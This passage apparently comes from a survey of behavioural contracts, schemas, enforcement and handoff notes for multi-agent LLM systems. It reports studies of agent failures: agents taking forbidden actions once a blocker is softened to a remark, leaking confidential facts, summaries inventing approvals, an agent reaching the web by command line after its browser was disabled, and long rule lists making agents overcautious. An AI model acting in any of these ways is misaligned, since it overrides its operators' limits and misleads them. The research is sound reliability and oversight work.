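- with probability at least $p$, every hard rule holds at every step; and
- with probability at least $p$, whenever the share of soft rules that hold falls below $1-\delta$, it returns to at least $1-\delta$ within $k$ steps.

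With ten soft rules, $p = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.10$ and $k = 3$, the agent may break one soft rule at any time. If it breaks two at once, it has three steps to fix at least one. This is sensible for rules about a report's tone, but the restriction on West's sales has to be a hard rule, because correcting a breach three steps after publication would be too late.

Bhardwaj's contract defines the postcondition as the final states in which all the invariants hold, with no separate condition on the result. An agent that stops before opening any ledger could easily satisfy it. A handoff contract also needs to state what the receiver must deliver.

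For chains, Bhardwaj requires two conditions besides matching data types and $R_A$ implying $P_B$. First, the sender's recovery must leave the receiver's precondition true. If A goes back to the ledgers to correct a mistake, its new figures must be in euros too. Second, B's rules must not forbid anything that A's rules permit. The second condition is stricter than most teams would want, because it rules out letting A open a confidential ledger that C may not open, and such a difference in access is a good reason to have separate agents.

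Under these conditions, the chance that a whole chain keeps its contracts is at least the product of the chances for each agent and each handoff. With five agents at 95 percent and four handoffs at 98 percent, it is

$$0.95^5 \times 0.98^4 \approx 0.714$$

The product assumes that, given a good handoff, one agent's success doesn't depend on another's. Bhardwaj warns that the product is too optimistic when the agents share a model. But if shared weaknesses make the agents fail on the same tasks, more runs succeed from end to end than the product predicts. Shared weaknesses are more harmful when one agent checks another's work, because the checker may miss the same errors.

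### Does the drift bound hold?

The most ambitious claim in *Agent Behavioral Contracts* concerns drift, an agent's gradual departure from its contract over a long session. A score $D$ between 0 and 1 combines the share of broken rules with the difference between the agent's recent actions and those in a well-behaved reference session. Bhardwaj models it as

$$dD = (\alpha - \gamma D)\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

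Here $\alpha$ is a constant push away from the contract, $\gamma$ is the strength of recovery, and $\sigma\,dW$ is random noise. This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. In the long run, drift $D$ has mean $\alpha/\gamma$ and variance $\sigma^2/(2\gamma)$. If $\alpha$ is 0.02 and $\gamma$ is 0.2, average drift settles at 0.1.

The mathematics is standard, but applying it to agents assumes that $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ stay constant, that recovery strengthens in proportion to drift, that the noise is Gaussian, and that the session is long enough for drift to settle. Bhardwaj also highlights the case $\gamma > \alpha$, but that guarantees only that the average score is below 1, and the score cannot exceed 1 anyway.

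In the model, average drift moves quickly towards its long-run level at first, then flattens out. Bhardwaj's 12-turn sessions show something closer to the reverse. With GPT-5.2, drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns, then climbed to 0.169 by the twelfth. The other three models also drifted more in the second half. Bhardwaj treats these curves as confirmation because drift stayed below an alert threshold, but when drift is still rising at the end of a session, we can't tell where it will stop.

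Removing recovery is a more direct test. Without it, $\gamma$ should fall to zero and drift should grow without limit. In shorter sessions of six turns, GPT-5.2's average drift was 0.084 with or without recovery, and the other three models showed no difference either. The bound is a correct theorem, but these agents do not seem to follow the process it describes. The averages were the same to three decimals even when Bhardwaj removed every rule from the contract, which is strange for a score that partly counts broken rules. Agents without contracts had no drift score, so there is no evidence that contracts reduced drift.

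The main comparison raises a similar doubt. Across seven models, agents with contracts broke soft rules an average of 6.15 times per session, against 0.10 for agents without. Bhardwaj argues that contracts reveal violations that would otherwise go unseen. But the 0.10 comes from running the same evaluator afterwards on the sessions without contracts, so the evaluator should have found the violations there too. Either the contracts made the agents' behaviour worse or the two measurements differ in some way. Contracts made little difference to compliance with hard rules, which was 97.3 percent with them and 96.1 percent without. The definitions are still useful for writing down what an unreliable agent must do, but these experiments are weak evidence that the contracts improve behaviour.

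### When no answer is the right answer

A Hoare triple and the assume-guarantee formula both allow any result when the precondition is false. This is dangerous for an agent. If A cannot open the West ledger, it may report sales of zero, and the company's total becomes a believable 7.3 million euros.

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, deals with this by making some kinds of failure part of the contract. The contract covers the request, the required evidence, the requester's authority, the acceptable outcomes, how to judge them, and limits on time and cost. Any outcome in the acceptable class fulfills the contract, and that class can include both "three amounts in euros" and "two amounts, and a statement that the West ledger would not open".

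These promises depend on distinguishing missing evidence from a verified negative. Song has the system mark each lookup as resolved, empty, failed or out of date. If a required item is not resolved, the agent must not replace it with zero or "no". An empty result needs its own rule, because a ledger with no entries for the quarter could mean either no sales or late bookkeeping. The contract has to specify which reading applies, based on how complete the source is.

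In Song's worked example, a program must find 600 kilowatts of capacity at two data centres. One can supply 400, and the record for the other is missing. Code that treats the missing record as zero reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts. Code that follows the contract reports insufficient evidence and names the missing site. If the record exists and shows zero, both versions correctly report the shortage.

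An agent that cannot finish has three options. It can abstain, withholding a conclusion because evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory. It can escalate, passing the decision to a responsible person. Or it can ask the requester to clarify an ambiguous request. Agent A should abstain on West if the ledger won't open, escalate if someone asks it to release the unaudited figure, and ask for clarification if "the quarter" could mean the calendar quarter or the financial one. An agent could misuse abstention to avoid everything difficult, so Song also counts abstentions that the evidence did not justify.

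Song adds three rules for handoffs:

- A subagent may do only what its parent and the original requester are both allowed to do. A program outside the model works this out at each handoff.
- Verified facts, hypotheses and known gaps in the evidence travel in separate fields. A receiver may not turn a hypothesis into a fact without checking it independently.
- Every change to data or to the outside world has one named owner. Subagents propose changes, and the owner decides.

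Separating facts from hypotheses would help C in particular. B's forecast rests on an assumption about growth, so C should not present it the same way as last quarter's sales.

Song reports no controlled experiment. The data-centre example ran as ordinary code with no language model, and the paper's other case study uses figures invented for illustration. The case for these rules is that they address failures other researchers have recorded, such as the agent that said it had no web access when it did.

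### Limits on time and money

The other gap in the Hoare triple is that it doesn't guarantee the work will finish. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, recount a case from 2025 in which two research agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. The contract Ye and Tan propose has seven parts: inputs, outputs, permitted skills, a resource budget, a time limit, success conditions and stopping conditions. It ends in exactly one of four ways: the agent fulfils it, breaks a limit, runs out of time or is cancelled. None of these fits an agent that correctly reports that a ledger is unreadable, unless the success conditions allow for such a report.

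An orchestrator must not allocate more to its subagents than its total budget. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10 to 15 percent and returning what subagents don't use to a common pool. This makes the orchestrator responsible for the shared limit. No agent had that responsibility when Heng's agents overran their joint limit of 20 commands.

An agent can exceed its token budget during a model call, because the program gets the token count only after the call ends and can then only block the next one. In a test with 50 research topics, one agent used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 before the program stopped it. The reserve should therefore cover at least one unusually long call.

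Limits can also reduce quality. In another test, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it on 70 programming problems. With limits, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the share of problems solved fell from 60.0 to 52.9 percent. The drop in problems solved is not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The limited agents also had half as many rounds of revision and saw running updates on their budget, so we can't attribute the savings to the token limit alone.

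### A contract for agent A

The following contract from the orchestrator to agent A applies these ideas. The budget and deadline are invented, and a real system would set them based on earlier runs.

| Field | Term | Whose duty |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Return last quarter's sales for North, South and West, for use in a forecast and an investor report | A |
| Inputs | Paths to the three current ledgers, the first and last day of the quarter, and working read access | Orchestrator |
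| Units | Give each amount in euros, beside the ledger's original figure and unit. A converts, and no later agent converts again | A |
| Constraints | Attach to each amount any restriction on its use, in the ledger's own words. Write "none found" only after looking for one | A |
| Evidence required | For each amount, the ledger's version, the row it came from, and whether the lookup was resolved, empty, failed or out of date | A |
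| Permitted actions | Read the three ledgers and run calculations. Do not edit files, send messages outside the team or start other agents | A, with access controls set by the orchestrator |
| Budget | 40,000 tokens and 20 tool calls | A, with a program keeping count |
| Deadline | 15 minutes after the start | A, with a program keeping time |
| Owner | A answers for the extraction, the orchestrator for accepting it, and the finance director for any release of unaudited figures | As named |
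| Failure outcomes | If the dates are unclear, ask before starting. If a ledger is missing or unreadable, return the other amounts, name the gap and give no total. If entries conflict, return both and escalate to finance. If time or budget runs out, return finished items marked "incomplete" | A |

The inputs are the precondition, and the goal, units, constraints and evidence make up the postcondition. The ban on editing files is an invariant, which read-only access can enforce throughout the task.

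The orchestrator does not need to know about the restriction on West in advance. It only has to require A, the only agent that opens the ledger, to look for restrictions and report them. C's contract can then require a status for every figure and forbid C to publish a restricted one. It must also forbid any total that would let a reader work out the restricted figure. That rule belongs in a contract for the whole report, which Song recommends writing before the contracts for individual agents.

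Because A's contract also accepts failure outcomes, the test for a chain changes so that every accepted outcome must either satisfy B's precondition or go to a step other than B. If A returns two amounts and names a gap, it has kept its contract, but B cannot start. The orchestrator needs a branch for that case, such as finding the missing ledger or asking finance for the figure. Without that branch, the orchestrator may pass the two amounts to B because A kept its contract.

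### Work that nobody can specify in advance

Contracts work well for extracting figures. It is harder to see what to put in one for research, design or writing, where part of the job is to find out what a good result would be. Song accepts that open-ended creative work may not benefit from preconditions and postconditions.

But a contract can set the criteria for success without describing the answer or the method. Ye and Tan borrow this idea, the incomplete contract, from economics. The orchestrator can't write next quarter's sales into B's contract, but it can require B to start from the figures A delivered, state its growth assumption, give a range, list its sources and stop at a set cost. It can also name the person who decides whether the growth assumption is acceptable. These terms would have caught the forecast that started from 5.0 million euros, while leaving the forecasting method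 to B.

Contracts can also change during the work. An agent that learns something new can propose a different goal, as long as it doesn't quietly change its own. In Song's method, discoveries about the data go back to the contract's owner, who may narrow the task, approve another source or add a case where the agent should abstain. For exploratory work, a short contract for the next step, followed by a review, is probably more useful than a long one for the whole project.

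B could meet every term and still show poor judgement, for example by choosing a foolish growth rate. Adding terms does not solve this problem, and the customer-service test suggests that a long list of rules in a prompt can make an agent refuse work it should do. Bhardwaj also warns that a contract with a few shallow rules can produce high compliance scores and false confidence.

Requirements that nobody thought of are harder still. Suppose the South ledger contains a note that some of its customers moved to a new East region halfway through the quarter. The contract names only three regions, so A can meet every term and return three correct amounts, but the company's total will be too low. The orchestrator could also require A to report anything in the ledgers that bears on the goal. A would then have a reason to mention East, but it would still have to recognise that the note mattered.

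## Writing the promises so that software can check them

A's contract is mostly prose. An agent can follow a sentence such as "give each amount in euros", but ordinary code can't check whether it did until someone turns the sentence into named fields and rules. The usual starting point is a schema, which lists the required fields, the type of value in each, and sometimes the only values allowed. Comparing a delivery with a schema is a deterministic check, meaning that ordinary code does it and gives the same result for the same input.

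### What a schema catches and misses

Suppose the schema for A's delivery requires three entries, named North, South and West, each with a number called "amount". A delivery fails if it omits West or gives "about three million" instead of a number. But the delivery that ruined the investor report passes, because 4,200 is a number.

A better schema makes A state the unit and keep the original figure:

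| Field | What the schema allows | Correct entry for North |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger figure | A number | 4,200 |
| Unit | "euros" or "thousands of euros" | "thousands of euros" |
| Amount in euros | A number | 4,200,000 |
| Lookup | "resolved", "empty", "failed" or "out of date" | "resolved" |
| Restriction | Text, which may not be blank | "none found" |

A delivery with 4,200 in both number fields would still pass, because standard JSON Schema, the most common schema language, can't multiply one field by another. A line of ordinary code can multiply North's 4,200 by 1,000 and reject any amount other than 4,200,000.

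That rule fails if A labels North's figure "euros", since 4,200 times one is 4,200. To catch this error, the program needs a number that A did not supply. If finance keeps its own total $T$ for the quarter, a reconciliation rule can compare it with the sum of A's regional amounts $a_r$:

$$\left|\sum_r a_r - T\right| \le \text{a small tolerance}$$

With $T$ at 9.2 million, A's amounts fall short by 4,195,800 euros. That is exactly 999 times 4,200, which suggests that North's amount is missing a factor of a thousand. If finance has no such total, the program could read the unit from the ledger's heading.

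None of these rules would reveal that A overlooked the restriction on West. The schema can require text in that field, but it can't verify whether "none found" is true.

### Making the model keep to the schema

Constrained decoding makes a model produce only text that fits the schema. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability $p$. At each step, a program works out the set $V$ of tokens that could still lead to valid text, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest:

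$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in V} p(u)} \quad \text{for } t \in V$$

Suppose A has reached the unit field for North. The model would start "unclear" with probability 0.5, "euros" with 0.4 and "thousands of euros" with 0.1. The schema doesn't allow "unclear", so the program removes that option, and the other two probabilities rise to 0.8 and 0.2. A will probably write "euros", which is valid but wrong, and nothing in the delivery shows that the model was unsure.

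Every field needs an allowed value that means "unknown". For amounts, the schema should allow an empty field if the lookup field gives the reason. Otherwise, A would have to invent a number when the ledger is unreadable. JSON Schema can express this condition.

### Three levels of assurance

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, studied how real programs enforce such terms. They examined 496 call sites in 40 popular open-source agents, including Codex and Gemini CLI. A call site is a place where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. They sorted the constraints by how strongly the program enforces them. The last column of the table applies their levels to the investor report.

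| Level | How the constraint can fail | Keeping West's figure out of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only: the program asks the model to comply and never checks | The model errs, or hostile text misleads it | Tell C not to publish the figure |
| Code-checked: the program tests the constraint and rejects or repairs a violation | The check has a bug or a gap | Search C's draft for the figure |
| Capability-bound: the agent lacks the means to break the constraint | Someone left another route open | Give C neither the figure nor any total that includes it |

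The researchers found 5,017 constraints in the programs, of which 70.5 percent were code-checked, 7.6 percent were capability-bound and 21.9 percent were prompt-only. Among constraints on the request itself, such as instructions and output formats, 67 percent were prompt-only. Code can't test some of these, such as an instruction to reason carefully, but it could easily check 268 others, which concerned form. In TradingAgents, for example, the prompt limits the market analyst to eight indicators with exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call. The programs requested schema-conforming output only 59 times.

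Finding the checks a program lacks is harder, because a missing check leaves no trace in the code. Weng and colleagues divided this work among agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent described what each call had to achieve. Another, which never saw the code, derived the constraints the call needed and gave a concrete failure that each constraint would prevent. A third listed what the code enforced, and a fourth compared the two lists. Three of the researchers reviewed the results, making 17,428 judgements in all.

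The programs fully enforced only 37 percent of the 2,699 constraints they needed. Code ran checks both before and after the call at 82 percent of the call sites, but only 5.3 percent met their whole contract. The checks mostly tested whether a reply had the right form and neglected its meaning, such as whether a proposed action was one of those available. They would also let A's 4,200 through, because it has the right form.

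Some checks approved whatever they could not evaluate. Gemini CLI has an optional safeguard that asks a model whether a tool call complies with a security policy. Five of the six paths through that code allow the call, including when the model's reply is empty or unreadable. If a check does not finish, an orchestrator has to treat the delivery as if it had failed the check.

The 5.3 percent figure depends on what the agents and reviewers thought each call needed, and other analysts might have listed fewer requirements. Only 114 of the 1,697 gaps lay on a path by which a bad reply could cause a security problem. That count excludes gaps whose only effect was a failed run or lower quality, such as a wrong sales figure. The 114 gaps came from 60 underlying weaknesses, of which 38 proved exploitable in tests. Small code changes stopped the original exploit in all 38.

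Removing a capability is the best choice when the agent doesn't need it for the task, especially if misuse would be irreversible. A only has to read ledgers, so it should have no tool for editing files or sending e-mail. Developers seldom do this. Only 25 percent of the constraints that called for a capability limit had one. Every route to the capability also has to be closed. The agent in Shekkizhar and colleagues' traces whose browser tool was off could still fetch pages from the command line. Withholding information also limits what an agent can do. If C never receives the company's total, it can't report it, and it can't print B's forecast either if readers could work out the total from it.

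A code check is useful when an agent needs a capability only within limits, such as issuing refunds up to a set amount. Terms stated only in the prompt are for judgements that code can't make, such as whether a note in a ledger is relevant to the goal. The brief should also mention the code-checked terms, so that the agent doesn't waste attempts on work the program will reject. This list should be short, because a long one can make an agent overcautious.

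### What the standard protocols carry

Developers who connect agents from different makers need a shared message format. The two dominant open protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which governs how an agent uses a tool, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which governs how one agent delegates work to another.

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server offers tools, each with a name, a description, an input schema and, optionally, an output schema. The current specification, MCP's *Tools* (2026), requires a server that declares an output schema to return data that fits it, and recommends that the program receiving the data check it. An accepted MCP proposal lets these schemas use the full 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, including combined conditions.

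Output can match a schema and still use the wrong unit. In the specification's own example, a weather tool returns a temperature, which the schema defines as a number. The unit, Celsius, appears only in the written description, so a server that returned 72 for a mild day in Fahrenheit would pass the check, just as A's 4,200 did.

Many servers promise less than the protocol allows, or don't keep their promises. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey of the code of 22 popular servers, found that 18 returned results only as text, and that ten of those converted the data into prose or a similar format, which discards its structure. A user's report on Apple's developer forum, *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, describes a server that declares an output schema with a required field but returns no structured data. A program that skips the recommended check would not detect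 the omission.

MCP also distinguishes errors that a model can probably fix, such as a date in the wrong format, from malformed requests that it probably can't. A tool can reply that it needs more input before it can finish. The protocol stopped keeping a session between calls in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A tool that needs to keep data between calls, such as a half-filled shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model must supply in later calls. If one agent takes over from another and the handoff note omits the identifier, the new agent can't find the basket.

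A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the client sees nothing of its tools, memory or plans. The first stable version dates from March 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains its four main objects:

- An agent card describes an agent's skills, its address and how to log in.
- A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a current state.
- A message carries text, files or structured data.
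- An artifact is what the task produced.

A task can be submitted, working, completed, failed, cancelled, rejected, waiting for input or waiting for authorisation. The ninth state, "unspecified", is a technical placeholder. These states cover several outcomes in A's contract. For example, A can set the task to "input required" if the quarter's dates are unclear. But the protocol doesn't specify whether a task that ends with two amounts and an unreadable ledger is "completed" or "failed", so the developers on both sides have to agree on that.

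The delivering agent also decides when to mark a task "completed", and there is no state for work that the client has accepted. "Rejected" means that the agent declined the task. Once a task is complete, sending it another message causes an error, so an orchestrator that finds a fault must open a new task, which can refer to the old one.

An agent card specifies results less precisely than an MCP output schema can. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the A2A protocol's data types, a skill has a written description, example requests and the media types it accepts and returns. A media type can show that A returns JSON, but not that the JSON will contain three regions. Agents can agree on more through extensions, and a card can mark an extension as required for clients.

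Agent frameworks handle this gap differently. The documentation for Pydantic's framework follows the protocol and lists only media types for a skill. PraisonAI's *A2AAgentSkill* adds optional input and output schemas, but an agent built with other software may ignore them. Neither protocol has a standard field for a currency unit, a spending limit or a ban on publication. Developers must add those terms to their own schemas and write the code that enforces them.

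### Rules about the order of actions

A schema tests one message at a time. Some promises concern the order of an agent's actions, such as the rule that it must look up a reservation before cancelling it. In logical notation, the rule is

$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel}\;\; \exists g \in \text{Lookup}: \quad g \prec c \;\wedge\; \text{id}(g) = \text{id}(c)$$

Every cancellation $c$ must come after a lookup $g$ of the same reservation. If the rule did not require the reservation identifiers to match, an agent could look up one reservation and cancel another without breaking it.

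*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for an airline, under which the earlier call must also have confirmed that the passenger has not yet flown any part of the trip. Another rule requires the refund amount to come from the reservation data that the agent looked up. Similar rules would suit A. If A must open a ledger before reporting a figure from it, a program can catch A reporting on three ledgers after opening two. If each figure must come from what the ledger returned, A can't fill a gap with an invented zero, though it could still copy the wrong row.

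ContrAgent, the system that Xiao and colleagues tested on customer-service agents, turns each rule into a state machine that reads the agent's tool calls one by one. For a single reservation, the machine starts in the state "not looked up" and moves to "looked up" after the lookup. If the agent tries to cancel the reservation while the state is still "not looked up", ContrAgent blocks the call before it runs.

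Rules about what must happen after an action are harder to enforce. If a confirmation message must follow every refund, the program can remind the agent to send it, but it can't establish a breach while the session is running, because the message may still come. It can do so only when the session ends, and by then the money has already been refunded.

Enforcing the rules with ContrAgent added a median of 0.135 seconds to customer-service tasks that took about 2 seconds. Having a second model judge every call added 1.34 seconds. When the researchers checked recorded runs of 23 models against the rules, they found false alarms in less than 1 percent of safe runs for 19 of the models and at most 4.5 percent for the other four.

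They also checked recorded runs from another customer-service test. Depending on the area, Claude 3.7 solved 25 to 60 percent of the tasks in all four attempts, but it solved no task in all four attempts without breaking a procedural rule. The zero overstates the problem, because between 97 and 99 percent of the successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which is enough to explain it. A count of broken rules is of little use unless it separates serious violations from formalities.

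ContrAgent checks one call at a time, so an agent may discover halfway through a task that the rules forbid its next step. Soteria has the agent write a plan first, as a set of steps with conditions for moving between them. The program verifier Dafny then tries to prove that every call meets its precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules. In one example, the agent plans to look up a reservation, confirm that the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, and cancel it. Dafny rejects the plan because no step checks whether the passenger has already flown. While the agent works, a monitor also blocks any call that breaks a rule, and the plan shows the agent what it can do instead.

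He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. Soteria broke no rules, while no other method avoided violations on more than 93 percent of the tasks in any set. The table shows the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed without breaking a rule.

| Tasks | Best other method | Soteria |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 11.6% | 18.6% |

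The perfect compliance comes from the monitor. Without it, verifying plans only reduced violations on the airline tasks from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the count of zero violations is measured against the final list of rules. Enforcement also reduced the number of tasks completed. With no enforcement, Opus finished 30.2 percent of the file and document tasks, though it broke rules in more than half of those.

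On the airline tasks, Bhardwaj's behavioural contracts, one of the other methods, raised the share without violations from 64 to 90 percent with GPT-5.4-mini, but lowered it from 58 to 54 percent with Gemini 3 Flash and from 58 to 52 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5. So whether these contracts help seems to depend on the model.

Soteria more than doubled the cost of an airline task with Opus, from about 32 to 80 cents, because the agent had to plan again after each message from the customer. On the file and document tasks, which needed only one plan, it cut the cost from 97 to 43 cents. Each set of tasks also had between 24 and 41 rules, which took people a few hours to write and check. An airline that handles cancellations every day can reuse its rules thousands of times. For a report written four times a year, a schema, a reconciliation rule and read-only access to the ledgers are probably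 enough.

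## What the sender must pass on with the task

A's contract and schema determine what A has to deliver, but C learns about West only from a handoff note, because it doesn't read the ledgers or watch A work. Whoever writes that note therefore decides what C will know. Several experiments from 2026 measured what such notes lose, and their results agree that facts survive much better than the rules for using them.

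### Facts survive better than rules

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, wrote 36 office scenarios on topics such as scheduling, personnel and legal work. Each has a short transcript with facts that the next agent needs and rules about what it may disclose, such as "for the coordinator only". A model turned each transcript into a note, and a model judge scored every rule and fact 1 if the note kept it intact, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if missing.

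| Model | Rules, free summary | Rules, 25-word limit | Facts, 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.98 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

The paper's headline result is a fall from about 0.80 to 0.57, close to DeepSeek's. The other two models started higher. Under the limit, the three models omitted 25 to 39 percent of the rules entirely, but none of the facts.

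Hedges such as "not confirmed" fared worse than bans on disclosure. With 25 words, GPT-5-mini scored 0.48 on hedges and 0.87 on bans, and DeepSeek scored 0.38 and 0.68. West's status contains both kinds of rule, since the figure is unaudited and not for publication.

The cause remains unclear. One plausible explanation is that models treat rules as commentary and facts as substance, but when Wang and colleagues tested this by relabelling the same rules from "context" to "instructions", survival changed by at most 0.07, sometimes up and sometimes down.

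A limit of 25 words is harsh, and the transcripts averaged only 29 words, but the researchers also summarised 493 recorded agent runs prepared by another team. In those runs, rules scored 0.47 in free summaries and 0.28 in short ones, while facts stayed at 0.94 or above.

Stronger models lose rules too. When an agent's context window fills up, most systems replace the history with a summary and let the agent continue, in effect a handoff from the agent to itself. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one test, the agent had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. The first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and by the tenth about two were missing. In real sessions with users, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what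 to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can recover much of what it has built by rereading its files, but can't recover a dropped rule that was only in the conversation.

### A vague limit is little better than none

A sender can also pass on a rule in wording that doesn't work. Wang and colleagues gave agents notes that contained a sensitive fact and varied only the wording of the limit on sharing it. The table shows how many of 48 outputs disclosed the fact.

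| Limit in the note | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| "X is confidential" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Do not disclose X" | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Receivers told to "use discretion" leaked information in 73 percent of cases with GPT-5-mini and 50 percent with DeepSeek. They leaked in less than 15 percent of cases under every wording that explicitly mentioned disclosure. These figures count only leaks found by phrase matching. When a model judge also counted paraphrases, GPT-5-mini leaked 8 times when told "X is confidential" but still only twice when given the direct order. The sender should therefore give a direct order that states what the receiver must not do.

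The researchers also tried attaching a list of permitted audiences to each fact. With a correct list, neither GPT-5-mini nor DeepSeek leaked anything in 48 outputs. With the list reversed, GPT-5-mini leaked 44 times and DeepSeek 38 times. Misspelling the field's name caused 23 and 18 leaks, respectively. The correct lists came from the researchers' own annotations, so the test doesn't show that an agent could write them. A plain, explicit sentence worked about as well as the correct list, with 0 and 1 leaks in the same test.

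### How a stop turns into a remark

Some limits forbid an action until something else has happened. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* calls such a limit a blocker. In one of its scenarios, a company wants to send out a vendor summary before a deadline, but the security review has not approved it. A complete description of the blocker has four fields:

- **Stop status:** the agent must not send the summary now.
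- **Prerequisite:** the security review must approve it first.
- **Authority:** a named person or team can give that approval.
- **Fallback:** the agent may request the approval in the meantime.

In the experiment, a reviewing agent identified the blocker, another model call wrote the handoff note, and a third agent chose an action from the note without seeing the full policy. The main set has 1,296 episodes across six model configurations, and the reviewer identified the blocker correctly in every episode. In the vendor scenario, one note still mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The third agent acknowledged the gap and asked to send the summary anyway.

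To separate the note's effect from the receiver's, the researchers took 64 notes, most of which no longer presented the blocker as binding, and gave each one to two receiving models. They then either repaired the notes or left them unchanged and changed the receiver's instructions.

| Change | Receiver recognised the blocker | Receiver chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
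| Restore all four fields | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Restore all except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Tell the receiver to check for authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |

The authorisation check worked almost as well for that one decision. But 95.3 percent of the notes remained damaged, so an agent that later received a damaged note without the check would face the same risk.

In a separate comparison, adding the stop status alone eliminated forbidden actions, while adding the prerequisite alone reduced them from 81.2 to 73.4 percent. Telling the receiver that an approval is missing helps little unless the sender also says that work must wait for it. Part of this result comes from the set-up, because the receiver had instructions to act on explicit blockers and not to treat mere caveats as obstacles. A receiver without those instructions might respond less strongly to the stop status.

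Several conditions also included pressure to deliver, so 85.2 percent is not a rate to expect in ordinary work. Across all conditions in the main set, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning on did so in 58.3 percent of episodes.

A note can also contain permissions that nobody gave. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) confirmed false approvals in only 0.1 and 1.3 percent of the summaries from two open-weight models. But replacing the false approvals with neutral text cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, although Chu planned this analysis only after seeing the data. An approval in a note should therefore point to the message or record in which someone gave it.

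### Why summaries of summaries lose more

A sender can copy a rule that it has read, but unfinished work also produces observations that nobody understands yet. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studies such observations using 56 small text games in which an agent must work out hidden rules by experiment. In one game, for example, the agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The rules can be stated in 300 characters, and agents that received such a statement nearly always succeeded.

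Liu compared four ways of passing experience through eight lives. $M$, $F$, $C$ and $R$ are the average marks in the last four lives:

- $M$: one agent plays all eight lives and remembers everything.
- $F$: a new agent plays each life and receives the full record of the earlier ones.
- $C$: a new agent plays each life from a 300-character note, whose writer could read the full record.
- $R$: a new agent plays each life from a 300-character note, whose writer had only the previous note and its own life.

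The total loss then splits into three parts:

$$M - R = (M - F) + (F - C) + (C - R)$$

They are the cost of changing agents, the cost of summarising once and the cost of summarising summaries. On the ten worlds where the model gpt-6.1-sol lost the most, the figures were

$$4.24 - 1.65 = -0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82$$

Changing agents did not lose any marks. Letting each writer read the full record recovered 1.82 of the 2.59 marks lost, or 70 percent, without lengthening the note. The share recovered was 82 percent for gpt-6-astra but only 40 percent for the weaker gpt-5.6-terra, which was also worse at summarising a full record. Across all 56 worlds, gpt-6.1-sol lost much less, 0.64 marks, and recovered 0.39 marks.

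The loss arises because the writer doesn't know which observations will matter. Suppose the West ledger marks some rows with a "P" that A cannot interpret, so A leaves the mark out of its note. A later agent finds a key in which "P" means provisional, but doesn't know that any row had the mark. The agents miss the connection without reasoning badly, because the two pieces of evidence were never in the same context window. In Liu's worlds, a fact missing from one of gpt-6.1-sol's notes appeared in the next note only 14 percent of the time, while a correct fact was kept 89 percent of the time.

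Better instructions to the writer did not solve this. Asking gpt-6.1-sol to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open gave 1.57 marks, compared with 1.65 for the plain request. Raising the limit to 1,500 characters gave 3.83 marks, probably because the writer then had room for observations it could not yet explain.

Many deployed systems summarise their own summaries. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that rebuilding the context from the full history on every turn would take a lot of compute, so agents carry the shortened version forward, and each further round of summarising can only discard more. Handoffs happen less often than turns, so rereading the full record once per handoff takes less compute. Rereading becomes difficult when the record no longer fits into the writer's context window.

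Rules also get lost over several handoffs. In a three-step test by Wang and colleagues, when agents could recall only part of the earlier material, rule survival fell by a further 0.38 with GPT-5-mini and 0.28 with DeepSeek between the first note and the third. Leaks sometimes fell as well, because the later notes had lost the secret along with the rule. A drop in leaks is therefore poor evidence that a chain of agents preserves its rules.

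### When the receiver can look things up

A system can save the record and let the receiver search it, instead of having the writer reread it. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and gave the file's location in the summary. Task scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

This is consistent with Liu's result. In the worlds, the writer could see the earlier evidence when it wrote the note. An agent with a file opens it only if it suspects that something is missing, and a smooth summary gives no sign that a rule has been left out. Omissions also did less harm in the tasks because the agents' goals were fixed and most of their progress was on disk.

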